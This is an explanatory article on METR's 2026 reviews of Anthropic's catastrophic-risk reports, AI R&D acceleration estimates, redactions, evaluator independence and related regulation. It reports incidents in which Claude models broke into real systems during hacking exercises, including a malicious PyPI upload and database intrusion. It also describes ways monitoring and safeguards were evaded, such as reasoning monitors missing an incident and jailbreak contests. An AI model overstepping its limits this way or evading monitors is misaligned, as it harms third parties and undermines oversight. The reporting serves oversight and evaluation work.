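Anthropic has let METR, the non-profit that timed programmers working with and without AI, see some of its private material. In October and November 2026, METR published three assessments of the company's claims about catastrophic risk. It agreed that the risk had been low that summer, but it thought the evidence was weaker than Anthropic did, and it couldn't publish much of the evidence behind its own conclusions.

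Anthropic had already published a METR review in October 2025, alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In that report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk from the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible" and described the exercise as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

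### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR's October review was about misalignment, which here means the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions and contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic had made its case in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, among others. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long, and Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

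Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed). It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and considers it very unlikely that it has missed a severe form that affects everything a model does. If it has missed one, Anthropic calls it only "somewhat likely" that monitoring and other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

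Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

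The reason for agreeing affects how long the agreement will last. In simplified form, a catastrophe of this kind requires three things:

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(capable enough, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, if both)

With invented values of 10%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%, which is low because the model has only a 1% chance of being capable enough. If a later model has a 50% chance, the risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5%, even though alignment and safeguards are as good as before. METR's agreement covers models that existed in July 2026 and is little evidence about their successors.

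Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. That second doubt makes a low risk rating much less reassuring. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's methods give a low rating 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they also give a low rating 60% of the time when the risk is high, a low rating reduces the 20% chance only to about 14%. If they gave a high risk a low rating only 5% of the time, the chance would fall to about 1%.

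The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member had already spent three weeks in the spring attacking part of that monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

More access wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, pointed out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she added that good scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks.

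### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

If limited capability is the main protection, it matters how quickly Anthropic is producing more capable models. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR could read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

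METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3.

Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

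METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as the review. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

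Brinsa's account includes these figures:

| Source | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of most of METR's team | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 |
| METR's main benchmark analysis | Growth in an index of benchmark scores after October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other assumptions about task difficulty | The same growth | 1.1 to 2.9 |
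| Informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff | How much faster people felt at their own work | About 12 |

At twice the old pace, a year's progress takes six months. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a pace as low as 1.3 times the old one or as high as 3 times, which would mean about nine months or four months.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of which models to include, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The result also depends on whether the earlier period was typical. If an index rises by 20 points a year now and rose by 10 a year before, the pace has doubled. But if the earlier years were unusually slow and the normal rate was 14, the current pace is only about 40% above normal. METR noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025.

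The staff's factor of 12 is consistent with METR's factor of 2, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the model to train, and the experiment may fail. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which is sensible because the programmers in its 2025 trial had badly misjudged their own speed.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, which is compatible with Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic's researchers had no consensus on AI's share.

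Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing them. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

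Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If it has found a way to improve models twice as fast, publishing the details could help its rivals do the same, which would harm Anthropic and possibly everyone's safety. But a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing or ambiguous result could give the same reason. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

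### The transcripts Anthropic missed

METR made one of its most useful contributions before it had read anything. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be simulated. The company had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet.

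In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that this search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic began the much larger search of 481 million transcripts only after this discovery. Anthropic itself reported the mistake in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It might have found the missing set anyway, but preparing the material for an outsider gave it a reason to look again at records it thought it had covered.

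Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September Anthropic thought Claude had been too ready to believe this, and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's database. To test whether Mythos 5 had really been confused, Anthropic restarted it from points in the transcript with the evidence edited. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence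 was unambiguous.

Anthropic also ran its monitors on the transcripts. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. This is an example of the monitoring weakness that concerned METR.

Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

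### Finding failures by running the model

The UK AI Security Institute found another incident without searching Anthropic's records. It gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and without the safeguards used in Anthropic's public models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings on 4 August.

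A reviewer who only reads a company's documents can't find a failure that the company's own tests never triggered. METR has sometimes had access to the models too. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the full chain of thought.

Open contests need no access to company records. In a 2025 challenge organised by the security company Gray Swan (2025) and the UK institute, members of the public made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and about 62,000 succeeded. One success is enough to refute a claim that a model will always resist a certain kind of attack. If nobody had succeeded, the claim could still have been false, because someone with more time, skill or money might find a way. The overall success rate of about 3.4% is a poor guide to how often models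 fail in ordinary use, because everyone taking part was trying to make them fail.

### Who controls access and publication

METR's terms have become more generous, but Anthropic still decides whether to offer them.

| Arrangement | What METR could see | What Anthropic could keep from publication |
|---|---|---|
| October review of misalignment risk | The internal version of the risk report | Anything, including the whole review |
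| November assessments of research acceleration | The private report, internal data and interviews | Non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions |
| Team inside Anthropic, announced 15 October | Almost everything available to Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis |

A company's veto over reviews can distort the public record without being used openly, because readers see only the reviews the company has allowed. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, and Jurkovic and colleagues reported making small changes after its comments but altering none of their conclusions. The review is quite critical, so the veto doesn't seem to have protected Anthropic much in this case.

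In the newest arrangement, six METR staff work inside Anthropic with the company's hardware and office space, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared such teams to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulators. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that many of them are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. By comparison, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would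 normally have to step aside.

The criticism that METR lacks authority is hard to answer, because METR can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic delay a model, hand over a document or renew an agreement. The evidence that personal ties have softened METR's conclusions is weaker, since it has publicly contradicted Anthropic several times in 2026. Friendships could still influence which questions METR asks, and readers couldn't detect that from its published reviews.

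Financial conflicts of interest are less of a concern with METR than with Arena, which earns its revenue from companies it ranks. METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no funding from AI companies. It also refuses gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. AI companies do give it significant free use of their models.

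But METR can't do this work without access that only the companies can grant. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't depend on the developer they assess or hold equity in it. METR meets this standard better financially than operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which should make it less reliant on one evaluator's opinion but won't reduce any evaluator's dependence on Anthropic.

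### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside reviewer also relies on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way the firings were communicated had discouraged open disagreement about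 safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. A company has to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while talking to a legitimate evaluator. But even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff have a new reason to be careful about what they tell METR. Evaluators often learn which documents to ask for from casual remarks, and people who are afraid of losing their jobs make fewer of them.

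OpenAI hasn't stopped working with METR altogether. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. The testing may have taken place before the dismissals.

Written permission, like that in Anthropic's agreement on the four incidents, would help in such cases. If employees know in advance that they may share confidential information with an evaluator, a later dispute over whether they should have is less likely.

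### Which rules require outside review

Most of the reviews described here were voluntary. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It has separately committed to giving an outside team ongoing access like that of an employee. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes a promise of outside testing "where appropriate" but no deadlines, according to The Next Web.

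California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to involve any.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Signing the code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, and following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

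The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access, a power METR has never had over Anthropic.
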